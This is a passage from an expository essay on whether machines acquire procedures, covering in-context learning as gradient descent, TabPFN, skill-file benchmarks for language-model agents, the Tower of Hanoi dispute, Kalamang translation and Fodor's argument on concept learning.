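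Translating the trained network's states into the optimal learner's worked well, but translating back was less accurate. Mikulik and his co-authors suspected that the network sometimes keeps separate states for "win, loss, win" and "loss, win, win". If so, it stores more than it needs, and no translation can recover its two states from the optimal learner's one. They also found that in bandit tasks even an untrained network's states could be matched closely to the optimal ones, because a random network tends to end up in a different state for every history. A match between states is therefore weak evidence by itself. The networks' outputs and near-optimal behaviour are better evidence that they don't rely on a crude habit.

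These results also show how little the bandit network acquires at run time. It can learn a fact about its situation, such as that the left machine pays 70 per cent of the time, but its method of learning was complete when training ended. The post office's program did the same thing, much less skilfully, when it moved the cut-off from 12 to 11.

### Learning a function from examples

Language models have a more flexible form of run-time learning. If a prompt contains "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a model such as GPT-3 continues with "dog", although the prompt doesn't tell it to translate from French. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the network gets better at a task from examples in its input while its weights stay the same. A transformer does this without recurrent memory, by using the whole text at each pass.

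The example doesn't show that the model has learned anything new, since its training data included a great deal of French. The prompt may only have selected one of the model's existing abilities. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch on tasks they could control completely, to distinguish learning a task from retrieving one already learned.

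Each task was a linear function of 20 inputs, which multiplies each input by its own hidden weight and adds up the results. These 20 weights define the task and are not weights of the network. A prompt listed example sets of inputs with their outputs, followed by a new set of inputs, and the network had to predict the output for the new set. Training used 32 million randomly chosen functions.

Twenty examples are just enough to work out 20 unknown weights exactly. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Least squares, the standard method for fitting such functions, would have had no error in either case, but the network's error was close to that of least squares for any number of examples.

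Memorisation can't explain the network's accuracy. If it had stored all 32 million training functions and always picked the closest one, its error would have been about 0.2. Garg and his co-authors also trained a network on only 10,000 functions. Picking the closest of those would have given an error of about 0.5, yet the network did about as well as before. It had evidently learned a general way of fitting linear functions, including ones quite unlike those in its training.

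Transformers had similar success with more complicated functions, including decision trees with four levels of tests. Given 100 examples in a prompt, a trained transformer could predict the outputs of a tree it had never encountered. Ordinary tree-learning algorithms, which choose one split at a time, did much worse with the same examples. But the transformer had an advantage because the test trees came from the same random process as its training trees, so it had effectively learned what sort of tree to expect.

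### One step of gradient descent

One explanation for how a network with frozen weights can fit a line is that it carries out gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Gradient descent, the basic method for training networks, measures how the error changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the network has to predict y when x is 3. The model to fit is y = wx, with w starting at zero. The error to reduce is half the sum of the squared differences between wx and y. One step of gradient descent changes w by

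step size × sum of (y − wx) × x

Since w is zero, the term wx disappears. With a step size of 0.2, the new value is

w = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2

and the prediction for x = 3 is 2 × 3 = 6, which is correct.

Attention, the part of a transformer that lets one position in the text draw on others, can get the same answer without ever calculating w. It compares the query with each example by multiplying their x values, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. It multiplies each of these scores by the example's y value and adds up the results:

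0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 0.2 × 30 = 6

This is the same sum in a different order. The frozen weights hold the step size and the instruction to compare x values and collect y values. The examples supply everything else, so if they change to (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same layer gives 9.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one layer of this kind can always reproduce one step of gradient descent for a linear model. They then trained a single layer on random linear tasks, with a new task every time, to see what it would learn. Its error was identical to that of a gradient step with the best step size. After they corrected for harmless differences in scale, its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) adds a proof that, under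 its assumptions about the data, one such layer can do no better than a single gradient step.

A single step isn't always good enough. In the worked example, 0.2 gives the exact answer because the squares of the two x values add up to 5, and 0.2 is one fifth. If the examples are (1, 2) and (3, 6), the layer predicts 12 for x = 3, even though the prompt gives the answer for x = 3 as 6. More layers can take more steps. Von Oswald and his co-authors found that networks with several layers also learned a correction that made them more accurate than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps.

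Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues independently reached a similar idea in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022). Their hand-built version needed several ordinary transformer layers to perform one gradient step. They showed that trained transformers perform like models fitted by gradient descent, but von Oswald and colleagues pointed out that this leaves it unclear whether training finds the hand-built weights. For the single simplified layer, the trained weights match the hand-built ones, so training does find them.

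### Do language models learn this way?

The clearest results come from a layer that uses its scores directly, unlike the layers in language models. A normal attention layer converts its scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with much more weight on the higher scores. In the worked example, the scores of 3 and 6 would become about 0.05 and 0.95, and the layer would return 3.9, a weighted average of 2 and 4. An average can't exceed the largest answer in the examples, a limit that also applies to random forests. Other parts of a full transformer can rescale the result, so the whole network doesn't have this limit, but the simple match with gradient descent is lost.

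Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that language models learn from their prompts by similar means, but they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. They mentioned a different mechanism, the induction head, that other researchers had found in transformers. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came after it, so it can continue a repeated pattern without fitting anything to it.

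Shen, Mishra and Khashabi tested the hypothesis in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), using a language model trained on ordinary text. One of their arguments is that a gradient step adds up the contributions of all the examples, so it gives the same result in any order, whereas a language model's answer can change when the examples are reordered. They also found that in-context learning and gradient descent changed the model's predictions in different ways.

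Other experiments suggest that examples sometimes do little more than identify the task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, and the models' scores on a range of classification tasks barely fell. A system fitting a rule to the examples should have done far worse. But in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues swapped the labels, so that positive reviews were marked negative and negative ones positive. Large models tended to follow the swap, and small ones did not. The large models evidently took something from the examples that contradicted what they had learned in training.

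All these language models are now old. The experiments don't point to a single mechanism, but they are compatible with a model recognising a familiar task when it can and otherwise working out the unfamiliar rule.

### Reading a whole table at once

TabPFN, a transformer for tables of data, puts in-context learning to practical use. It takes in a table of records with known answers, along with new records, and predicts the new records' answers in a single pass without changing its weights. Its developers trained it on around 130 million artificial tables generated from many kinds of random rules.

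To do the same job with a random forest, Breiman's algorithm builds a new set of trees from a bank's loan records, and the code that makes predictions uses only those trees. TabPFN instead takes the records as part of its input. Its weights contain the procedure for learning from them, which it acquired by training on other tables. If someone adds a record, TabPFN can use it in its next prediction, but a forest has to be retrained. TabPFN retains nothing between passes, so another program has to store the table and supply it each time.

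Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with random forests and other methods in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2025). On tables with up to 10,000 records, TabPFN was more accurate on average than all of them. For classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rivals did after four hours of tuning. Later in 2025, its developers reported that version 2.5 could handle 50,000 records and beat tuned tree-based methods on TabArena, a public set of tests. The developers have a commercial interest in these results, and because the results are averages, a random forest may still do better on some tables.

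TabPFN's design doesn't restrict its predictions to averages of the answers in the table, so it doesn't have the forest's strict ceiling. But it won't necessarily continue a trend correctly. That depends on whether some of the artificial tables it was trained on followed rules like the one behind the user's data. The programmers who designed those tables built in their own expectations about data, much as the designers of linear regression assumed a line.

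### How far the learned learner reaches

The bandit experiments had already shown this dependence on training. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on linked machines, where one machine's payout probability was always 1 minus the other's. These networks learned that every pull gives information about both machines, and they did better on new linked pairs than a network trained on independent machines. But they did worse on independent machines, because they relied on a link that those machines lacked.

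The networks did better when the link stayed and only the probabilities changed. Networks trained on linked pairs with payout probabilities of 25 and 75 per cent also did well on pairs with any other linked probabilities. Networks trained only on the hardest pairs, with probabilities of 40 and 60 per cent, did relatively poorly on other pairs.

Garg and colleagues' transformers were fairly robust as well. Doubling the size of the new input, or dividing it by 16, didn't increase the error much, and the transformers still did reasonably well when the new input came from a different region from the examples. Accuracy declined slowly with larger changes of scale.

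Whether a network learns a general procedure at all seems to depend on how varied its training tasks are. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on different numbers of linear tasks with random noise in the answers. With few training tasks, a network behaved as if every new problem had to be one of those tasks. Above a certain number of tasks, it behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that can fit any linear function.

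As an exaggerated example, suppose the training tasks were only y = 2x and y = 5x, and a prompt gives the points (1, 3) and (2, 6) and asks for y at x = 4. A network that chooses from its list will pick y = 2x, which fits the points better than y = 5x, and answer about 8. A network that has learned to fit lines will answer about 12.

This result is harder to predict from Shah's argument than the bandit results were. If training produces the best policy for the training tasks, the network should always choose from its list, however long, because every training problem came from it. Above the threshold, however, the networks lost a little accuracy on the training tasks but could also solve other tasks.

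Even then, the new tasks were all linear. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024), Qixun Wang and colleagues gave transformers examples from kinds of function that had not appeared in training. The networks tended to respond with the best-fitting function of a kind they had seen in training. For example, the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) lie on the curve y = x². The best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of about 2.57, so a network that can only fit such lines would predict about 10.3 at x = 4 instead of 16.

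Training therefore gives a learner its own hypothesis space, and freezing the weights preserves it. The learner may also fail to notice when a problem falls outside that space. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. Such an agent treats an unfamiliar problem as another draw from the tasks it trained on, just as MYCIN treated cholera as another infection. As a remedy, the paper proposes a different form of training, which made agents respond differently in simple decision experiments when they lacked knowledge.

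### One network for every program

The limits described so far are those of particular trained networks, and in principle a transformer with frozen weights could do far more. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that there is a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function given a suitable prompt.

The proof adapts the idea of the universal Turing machine. The prompt contains a program, encoded as a list of very simple instructions, followed by the program's input. The transformer carries out one instruction at a time and writes down what it did. Because it can't overwrite its text the way a Turing machine overwrites its tape, it uses attention to search its record and work out what the tape would now contain. When the program ends, the transformer writes the answer. The weights stay the same throughout, but a different program in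 the prompt makes the transformer compute a different function.

Unlike a random forest, the transformer can run for as many steps as the program needs, because it takes its own output as input. The theorem depends on this ability and sets no upper limit on the length of the text. It also requires the precision of the network's internal numbers to grow slowly with the length of the computation.

Qiu and his co-authors constructed the weights directly, and their theorem doesn't establish that training would produce them. A language model trained on text may be far from universal or may follow long programs unreliably. If a model carries out each step correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error.

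The theorem shows that a suitable prompt exists for every computable function, but it doesn't show how to find one for a problem nobody has solved. Someone who already knows the method must write it into the prompt, just as someone had to write the addition table on the universal machine's tape.

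## Is following a supplied procedure different from acquiring one?

A pupil who divides 952 by 7 by following a card of instructions writes down the same figures as a pupil who learned long division last year. Without the card, the first pupil may be unable to do the division. Language models now do much of their work by following instructions in their prompts, and a transformer with frozen weights can in principle carry out any program written into its prompt. Correct performance alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has acquired a procedure or is only following one it was given.

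### Source, persistence and transfer

Some maxims of Turing's reasoning machine came from an authority, and the machine produced others itself, for example by scientific induction. One maxim was not to use a method if another had proved quicker. For his puzzle about squares and digit sums, a teacher could tell the machine to test only perfect squares, or the machine could time that search and the alternative on a hundred similar puzzles and store the same maxim. The machine would behave the same either way, so its answers would not show whether it had a teacher.

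Procedures also differ in how long they last. Turing explained repeated instructions with the example of a mother who wants her son Tommy to call at the cobbler's every morning to see if her shoes are ready. She can ask him each day, or put up a notice in the hall that tells him to call, and to destroy the notice once he has the shoes. The notice lasts longer than a spoken request, but the visits depend on it, so if someone takes it down early, Tommy stops going to the cobbler's.

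Transfer is harder to judge, because a good card covers many cases by itself. The pupil with the card can divide 1,048 by 8 as easily as 952 by 7. A better test is a case the card does not quite cover, such as dividing 9 hours 55 minutes by 7. The method still works, but the 2 hours left over become 120 minutes, not 20. A pupil who only follows the card may get this wrong, while one who understands why remainders carry over will get 1 hour 25 minutes.

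Most schoolchildren acquire long division, though hardly any invent it. A supplied procedure can therefore become an acquired one if the pupil can still use it without the instruction card and can apply it to cases the card didn't cover. Arriving at a procedure without being shown it is a further achievement, and Lovelace said the Analytical Engine could not do this.

### The Tortoise's notebook

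The pupil with the card already has one ability that the card did not supply, which is the ability to follow it. Lewis Carroll showed in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) that more instructions cannot replace this ability. Achilles offers the Tortoise two premises and a conclusion:

A. Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.

B. The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.

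Z. The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept this as well, so the Tortoise has him write it in a notebook:

C. If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, and asks why he should accept Z. Achilles has to add another premise, D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z.

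The Tortoise does not draw the conclusion, and a written rule for drawing it only gives him one more sentence to apply. In 1945 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the story to argue that knowing how to do something cannot consist entirely of knowing truths about it.

A computer avoids the regress because part of it acts without needing a further rule. In Turing's account, a unit called the control makes the machine obey its instructions in the right order, and "is so constructed that this necessarily happens". His imagined learning machine also depends on how it is built. If a teacher tells it to do its homework, the machine may store this as a fact, combine it with the fact that everything the teacher says is true, and derive the command. It starts the homework only because its builders made it act on any command it has classed as well established.

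Language models are not guaranteed to follow instructions in English. The code that runs a model multiplies and adds as its programmers intended, but the model learns to follow written instructions through training, and some models do so more reliably than others.

Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) measured this habit in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*. They collected about 500 published skill files, written procedures for a language model to follow, and generated about 1,000 tasks from them. They tested 19 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs and carries out its actions. Another model graded each solution twice, once for reaching the goal and once for following the file. In one task, the model had to repair a script that used an outdated command. The goal was a working script, but the file also prescribed the new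 command and a particular way of logging in.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0 out of 100 for following the skill file, and the open-weight model GLM 5.1 scored 85.0. Kimi K2.6 and several others scored between 57 and 60. The researchers work for Tessl, which runs a registry of such files, and the grades came from a model, which is less dependable than a fixed test. Still, it is hard to attribute a gap of almost 30 points to the instructions when all the models had the same ones.

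### What a good skill file adds

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much skill files help models complete tasks. It used 87 tasks, selected from 400 proposals by 142 contributors, in eight fields including cybersecurity, finance and natural science. Each task came with one or more skill files, some with scripts or templates. The files had to contain expertise for a class of problems, and an automatic check rejected any that contained a task's numbers, file names or expected output. The task's instructions did not mention the files, so the model had to find the right one itself. A fixed program then marked the result pass or fail.

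Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on every task, with and without the files, for 9,396 runs in total. The files raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Every combination improved, but GLM 5.1 gained 25.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only 4.1. The pass rate also depended on the harness. With the files, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2 per cent of the time in Anthropic's own harness and 53.1 per cent in OpenHands, an open-source one.

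In one task, models had to use United States government data to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill file, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed in 1.9 per cent of attempts. With a file that named the standard distribution for such work, the Log-Pearson Type III, and gave the exact function calls, they passed in 68.5 per cent. Hydrologists have published a great deal about this distribution, so the models had probably seen it in training, and the file may only have pointed them to it.

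The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6). Li and colleagues suggest that training already covers the last two fields well, so a file adds less.

The average gain of 16.6 points is close to a best case. Reviewers rejected tasks that a model could solve without guidance and tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. The files came from the top quarter, by quality, of those in circulation. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not compare the files with irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the gain may come from longer input.

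On 13 of the 87 tasks, the files made results worse. Some prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked, and others replaced a better approach that the model would have taken by itself. Li and colleagues blame files that present one correct procedure without stating where it stops applying, much as MYCIN's rules left out their background conditions. *SoK*, a survey of research on such skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), includes a condition for when a skill applies in its definition of a skill. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points on average, so longer files are not the solution.

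### When models write the files

Curated files show what a model can do with someone else's procedure. A model that could write a useful file for itself would be closer to acquiring a method, but the evidence on whether models can do this is mixed.

Jiang and colleagues cite *SkillsBench* as finding that self-written files lowered the pass rate by 1.3 points on average. They put the gain from curated files at 16.2 points instead of 16.6, so both figures presumably come from an earlier version of the paper, from February 2026. The current version reports much larger losses with self-written files on the three combinations tested. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 43.0 to 34.9 per cent, GPT-5.5 from 46.8 to 35.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 36.0 to 24.5. Curated files raised the same three by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

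In these tests, a model first received the task and a guide to writing skill files. It was told to write files that would help with tasks of that type, without solving the task itself. A fresh copy of the model then attempted the task with only those files. Li and colleagues examined a dozen of these second-stage runs in detail. In ten of them the model never opened the files, so their contents can't have affected the result.

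When a model did use its file, it could repeat a mistake that it had written there as fact. In a task about the mass of a scanned object, the model wrote in its file that the coordinates were in millimetres and supplied a script to convert them. The resulting answer was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated file contained a warning against this assumption, although the organisers later changed the marking program to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the task may have been ambiguous. The clearest success for a self-written file was no better as evidence of a method. The model had inspected the app in the task and listed its faulty components and the items that the marking program would check. Like the stored answer "81" to Turing's puzzle, this list was useless for any other case.

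Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, tested 13 models on 382 workplace tasks covering 22 subjects, such as spreadsheets and databases. For each subject, they compared a file they had adapted from public, handcrafted sources with one that a leading model had drafted. Twelve of the 13 models fully solved more tasks with the model-written files.

However, the handcrafted files were a very weak baseline. Averaged over the 13 models, the share of tasks fully solved was 34.1 per cent with either no file or a handcrafted one, and 36.8 per cent with a model-written one. The strongest model, GPT 5.4, fully solved slightly more tasks with either kind of file than with none, but the share of individual tests it passed fell from 81.6 per cent to 79.4 per cent with the handcrafted files and 77.5 per cent with the model-written ones.

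The largest gains come from *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes its skill files after trying tasks. It uses two models, an executor and a curator. The executor, whose weights are frozen, attempts a series of tasks. After each attempt, the curator reads the record and can add, revise or delete skill files. A search program then picks files for the next task by matching words. The curator was trained by reinforcement learning on groups of related tasks and rewarded mainly when its files helped the executor with later tasks in the group.

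The tests used ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. An executor based on the small model Qwen3-8B completed 47.9 per cent of the chores without files, 53.1 per cent with an untrained curator's files, and 61.2 per cent with the trained curator's files. The trained curator also helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger executor that it had never worked with, raising its completion rate from 66.4 to 80.2 per cent.

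### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflict comes from differences in whether the model read the file. Belikova and colleagues placed each file directly in the prompt, and in *SkillOS* the search program supplied the relevant ones. In *SkillsBench*, the model read the curated files but left many self-written ones unread, so who wrote the procedure doesn't explain the whole gap between them.

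The human-written files also differed. Contributors to *SkillsBench* supplied files that suited each task. Belikova and colleagues' handcrafted file on databases covered only one job, converting an unknown database into a particular text format, whereas the model-written one was a broad reference in seven parts. A broad reference has an advantage when the tasks span a whole subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also drafted 288 of the 382 tasks, which may favour the kind of advice that models write.

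Perhaps the most important difference is how much information the model had when it wrote the file. In *SkillsBench*, the model had to write a procedure for a task it was told not to solve, and it was never told whether the procedure worked. The curator in Ouyang and colleagues' system could read the executor's attempts, and ALFWorld has only six kinds of chore, so a lesson from one attempt was likely to be useful again soon. When the researchers trained the curator on unrelated tasks instead of groups of related ones, the success rate fell from 61.2 to 57.3 per cent.

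The results of *SkillOS* look more like those of *SkillsBench* on competition mathematics and difficult science questions, where there was less to learn from earlier attempts. On these tasks, the small executor averaged 69.6 per cent without files, 68.9 per cent with files from an untrained curator, and 67.4 per cent with files from Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini is a far stronger model. The trained curator raised the average to 73.8 per cent. These differences are small and rest on three runs.

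Practice can also make a system worse at tasks it hasn't seen. Belikova and colleagues had five systems revise files after working on either one task or five. After practice on a single task, EvoSkill's pass rate rose 14.9 points on that task and fell 2.7 points on unseen ones. Hermes lost 1.4 points on unseen tasks after practising on one task, but gained 18.0 after practising on five. The other systems gained much less from the wider practice, and EvoSkill did worse. In a separate test, files about PDF documents that had improved through project managers' tasks made results worse on data scientists' tasks, and vice versa. The systems often wrote down a procedure that suited only one setting, and practice on similar tasks would not have revealed this.

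### The Tower of Hanoi

If a model fails at a task, we might expect it to succeed once someone hands it the method. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. A short procedure solves it for any number of disks, n:

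move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg

move the largest disk to the target peg

move the n − 1 disks from the spare peg onto it

The first and last lines use the whole procedure again on a smaller stack. If T(n) is the number of moves, then

T(n) = 2 × T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested whether reasoning models could write out every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well with a few disks but almost always failed with about ten. Both models still failed at about the same number of disks when the prompt included the algorithm.

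Critics replied that the test measured how much a model can write. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Claude Opus as a co-author, Alex Lawsen argued that long solutions exceeded the models' output limits and that models sometimes stopped deliberately after describing the pattern. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, models wrote one without difficulty. Lawsen later described the paper as a joke that had got out of hand and admitted it contained mistakes.

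The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. At roughly ten tokens a move, the final list takes about 2,600 tokens for eight disks and about 10,000 for ten, and it first exceeds the limit at 13 disks. A model that writes out the moves several times while reasoning could reach the limit with fewer disks. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues avoided the limit by letting models solve the puzzle in stages. They still found failures at around eight disks, so output limits are only part of the explanation.

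Small errors probably also contribute, since even a rare slip becomes likely over hundreds of moves, and one illegal move spoils the whole solution. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used a harness to keep errors from building up. They gave a small language model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and chose each move by majority among repeated answers. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

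The experiment is weaker evidence about acquisition than it appears. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so the models almost certainly had the algorithm before anyone put it in the prompt. That would explain why supplying it changed so little. It would also explain Lawsen's result, since writing the program requires knowing the method but not carrying out its steps. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow the procedure for longer, but that still wouldn't show whether they learned it from the prompt or already knew it.

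### One grammar book

To avoid this problem, an experiment needs something that is not in the training data. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The researchers gave language models a word list, a few hundred translated sentences, and material from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, which is several hundred pages long.

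Translations received scores from 0 to 100 based on how many short sequences of letters they shared with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. One of the researchers, who had learned the language from the same materials, scored 51.6 and 57.0. The model did worse than the person but far better than it could have done without the materials. It seemed to have read a description of a language and learned to apply it.

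In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock and colleagues tested which parts of the book improved translation. They separated its explanations, such as where the verb goes, from its translated example sentences, and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. A small conventional translation model trained on translated sentences did about as well as a language model given the whole book. The explanations were more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

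As Carroll might have expected, this weakens the claim that the models followed the book's rules. An explanation of Kalamang grammar helps only a reader who can apply it while composing a sentence, and the models apparently did little of that. They may still have learned something. Working out how to translate from finished translations is closer to acquiring a method than obeying a written rule is. But the models could already translate between many languages, and they may have used that ability unchanged, taking only words and phrases from the examples.

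### Which results show acquisition?

The gains from curated files in *SkillsBench* came from executing supplied procedures. People had worked out the procedures, and every run began in a fresh environment, so the model retained nothing afterwards. Meyerson and colleagues' million moves were also execution, as was the success of model-written files in Belikova and colleagues' comparison of 13 models. One leading model had drafted the files for all 13, so a small model that used them was still following another system's instructions.

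*SkillOS* provides the strongest evidence of acquisition. The system wrote and kept its own procedures, and they improved its performance on later tasks while the weights of both its models were frozen. In the formula for Turing's two kinds of rule, the two models belong to the permanent F and the collection of files is r. However, the curator had trained on the same kinds of chores, so it may have written down what it learned in training instead of what the executor had just discovered. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because curators trained on mathematics also improved results on household chores. A more serious doubt is whether the procedures were new to the executor. A note about checking its work may only prompt it to do something it could already do. The same doubt applies to Hermes's gains on unseen tasks after it practised on five others.

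The original Tower of Hanoi experiment and the Kalamang translations cannot answer this question, because the models may have had the relevant method from the start. A cleaner experiment would use an unpublished procedure that the system had to find by trial and error. The researchers would let the system keep only its own notes, confirm that it failed without them, and test it on cases the notes did not cover.

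## Can a system enlarge the range of methods open to it?

A system that keeps notes can add to its stock of procedures, but it has to write every note in a language it can already use. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that for this reason no learner, whether a child or a machine, can learn to express more than it could at the start.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor made the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and defended it in a debate with Noam Chomsky and Jean Piaget, published in 1980 as *Language and Learning*. Piaget held that children's thinking passes through stages, each more powerful than the one before. Fodor replied that children can't get from a weaker stage to a stronger one by learning.

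1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it is and testing them against experience.
2. A learner can't test a hypothesis that it has no means of expressing.
3. So anything it learns in this way is something it could already express.

Suppose a learner can name parcels and knows "and", "or" and "not", but lacks the concept "every". With three parcels, it can say "A is late and B is late and C is late". If there is no limit to the number of parcels, no such list is long enough. To learn "every" by testing hypotheses, the learner would have to test the hypothesis that people say "every parcel is late" when every parcel is late. It can't form that hypothesis without already having the concept.

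The argument also applies to machines. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, compare Fodor's inner language to Python, since no Python program adds to what the language can express. The design of a neural network likewise determines which weights are possible, and training only adjusts them within that range. The blog post *Fodor on Concepts* (2013) summarizes this as "no induction without a hypothesis space". The post office's learning algorithm, with its thirty possible cut-offs, is a small example.

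Fodor accepted that people might acquire concepts in other ways, such as through brain surgery or a blow to the head. He did not count these as learning, because the person's experience would give no reason for the new concept. By this standard, the post office's program does not learn when an engineer adds a test for Fridays to it.

Fodor later went further, arguing at a symposium that nobody can learn even a complex concept (transcribed in Niyogi and Snedeker 2005, *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*). To learn that a bachelor is an unmarried man, you have to think about being an unmarried man, and if you can think about that, you already have the concept. This argument leaves out how the learner arrives at the hypothesis. Lovelace already knew every operation on her twenty-five cards, and her achievement was working out how to order them for the Bernoulli numbers.

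### What a learner can reach

The psychologist Susan Carey rejects Fodor's premise that learning a concept is the same as forming and confirming hypotheses, according to Cognition and Culture's *Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?* Carey (2014) argues that children create new means of representation by a process she calls Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

Her main example is counting, and *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* summarizes the steps. Small children first learn "one, two, three, four" as a meaningless list, like "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". At about two and a half, English-speaking children hand over one fish when asked for one, but more than one when asked for any higher number. Later they match the words "one" to "four" with collections small enough to take in at a glance. Finally they work out that each further word means one more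 than the word before it, so words that began as placeholders now stand for numbers.

It is not obvious what makes the last step possible. *The compositional nature of number concepts* describes a computer model by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, which learns to count using a language much like a programming language. The model finds a procedure along these lines:

if there is one thing, say "one"

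otherwise, set one thing aside, count the rest, and say the next word in the list

This works up to the end of the list of words, so it is a method rather than a set of memorised answers. But the model's language already contained all the pieces, including a way for a procedure to use itself, so the language could express the counting procedure before the model found it. The philosopher Georges Rey made a similar objection to Carey. According to Rule and Piantadosi, he holds that bootstrapping may increase the expressive power a mind actually uses, but not what its inner language can express in principle.

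Rule and Piantadosi think that the limit in principle rules out nothing for humans. If a mind can carry out any computation, as a universal Turing machine can, its expressive power is already at the maximum. They argue that minds can do this, partly on the grounds that people can understand and use universal systems. Whether or not they are right about minds, ordinary programming languages can express any computation, apart from limits on memory. Python can already express every method that any program will ever use, but a programmer still has to find the one she needs.

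Limited resources make learning valuable. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time, so it cannot express an idea that needs six. If it names a group of three symbols, then names the other three as a second group, it can express the idea with two symbols. Psychologists call this chunking. It also shortens a search. Ten basic operations can form a million sequences of six. If a learner has already named a useful sequence of three operations as an eleventh, a program that uses it twice is one of only 121 sequences of two.

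Fodor knew about such limits but considered them theoretically uninteresting. They are often decisive for software, because a method that would take billions of years to find is not available in practice. His argument therefore sets a real limit on systems with weak languages, such as random forests, but hardly limits systems that can write general programs.

### Better use of knowledge or new knowledge

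Naming a group of symbols might only make a system more efficient. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, distinguished programs that improve by using their knowledge better from programs that acquire new knowledge. His later chapter, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, gives a more exact test, which is whether the program would give the same answers before and after learning if it had unlimited time and memory before each answer. If it would, it has become more efficient, which Dietterich called symbol-level learning. If its answers would differ, it has learned at the knowledge level.

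One of his examples is a program that judges whether it is safe to stack one object on another. It starts with a theory that lets it prove the answer for any two objects, though slowly. Given an example in which an object of volume 3 and density 2 rests on one of volume 5 and density 4, it proves that the arrangement is safe and extracts a shortcut from the proof, which is to multiply volume by density for each object and check that the upper one has the smaller result. The program is now much faster, but it can't answer any question it couldn't have answered before.

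The tree-learning program ID3, by contrast, goes beyond the information it is given. If its only example is a small red square labelled pretty, it classifies everything as pretty. If a large black square labelled ugly is then added, it infers that red things are pretty and black things are ugly. It could equally have inferred that small things are pretty and large things are ugly. The examples don't prove either rule, so the one ID3 chooses may be wrong.

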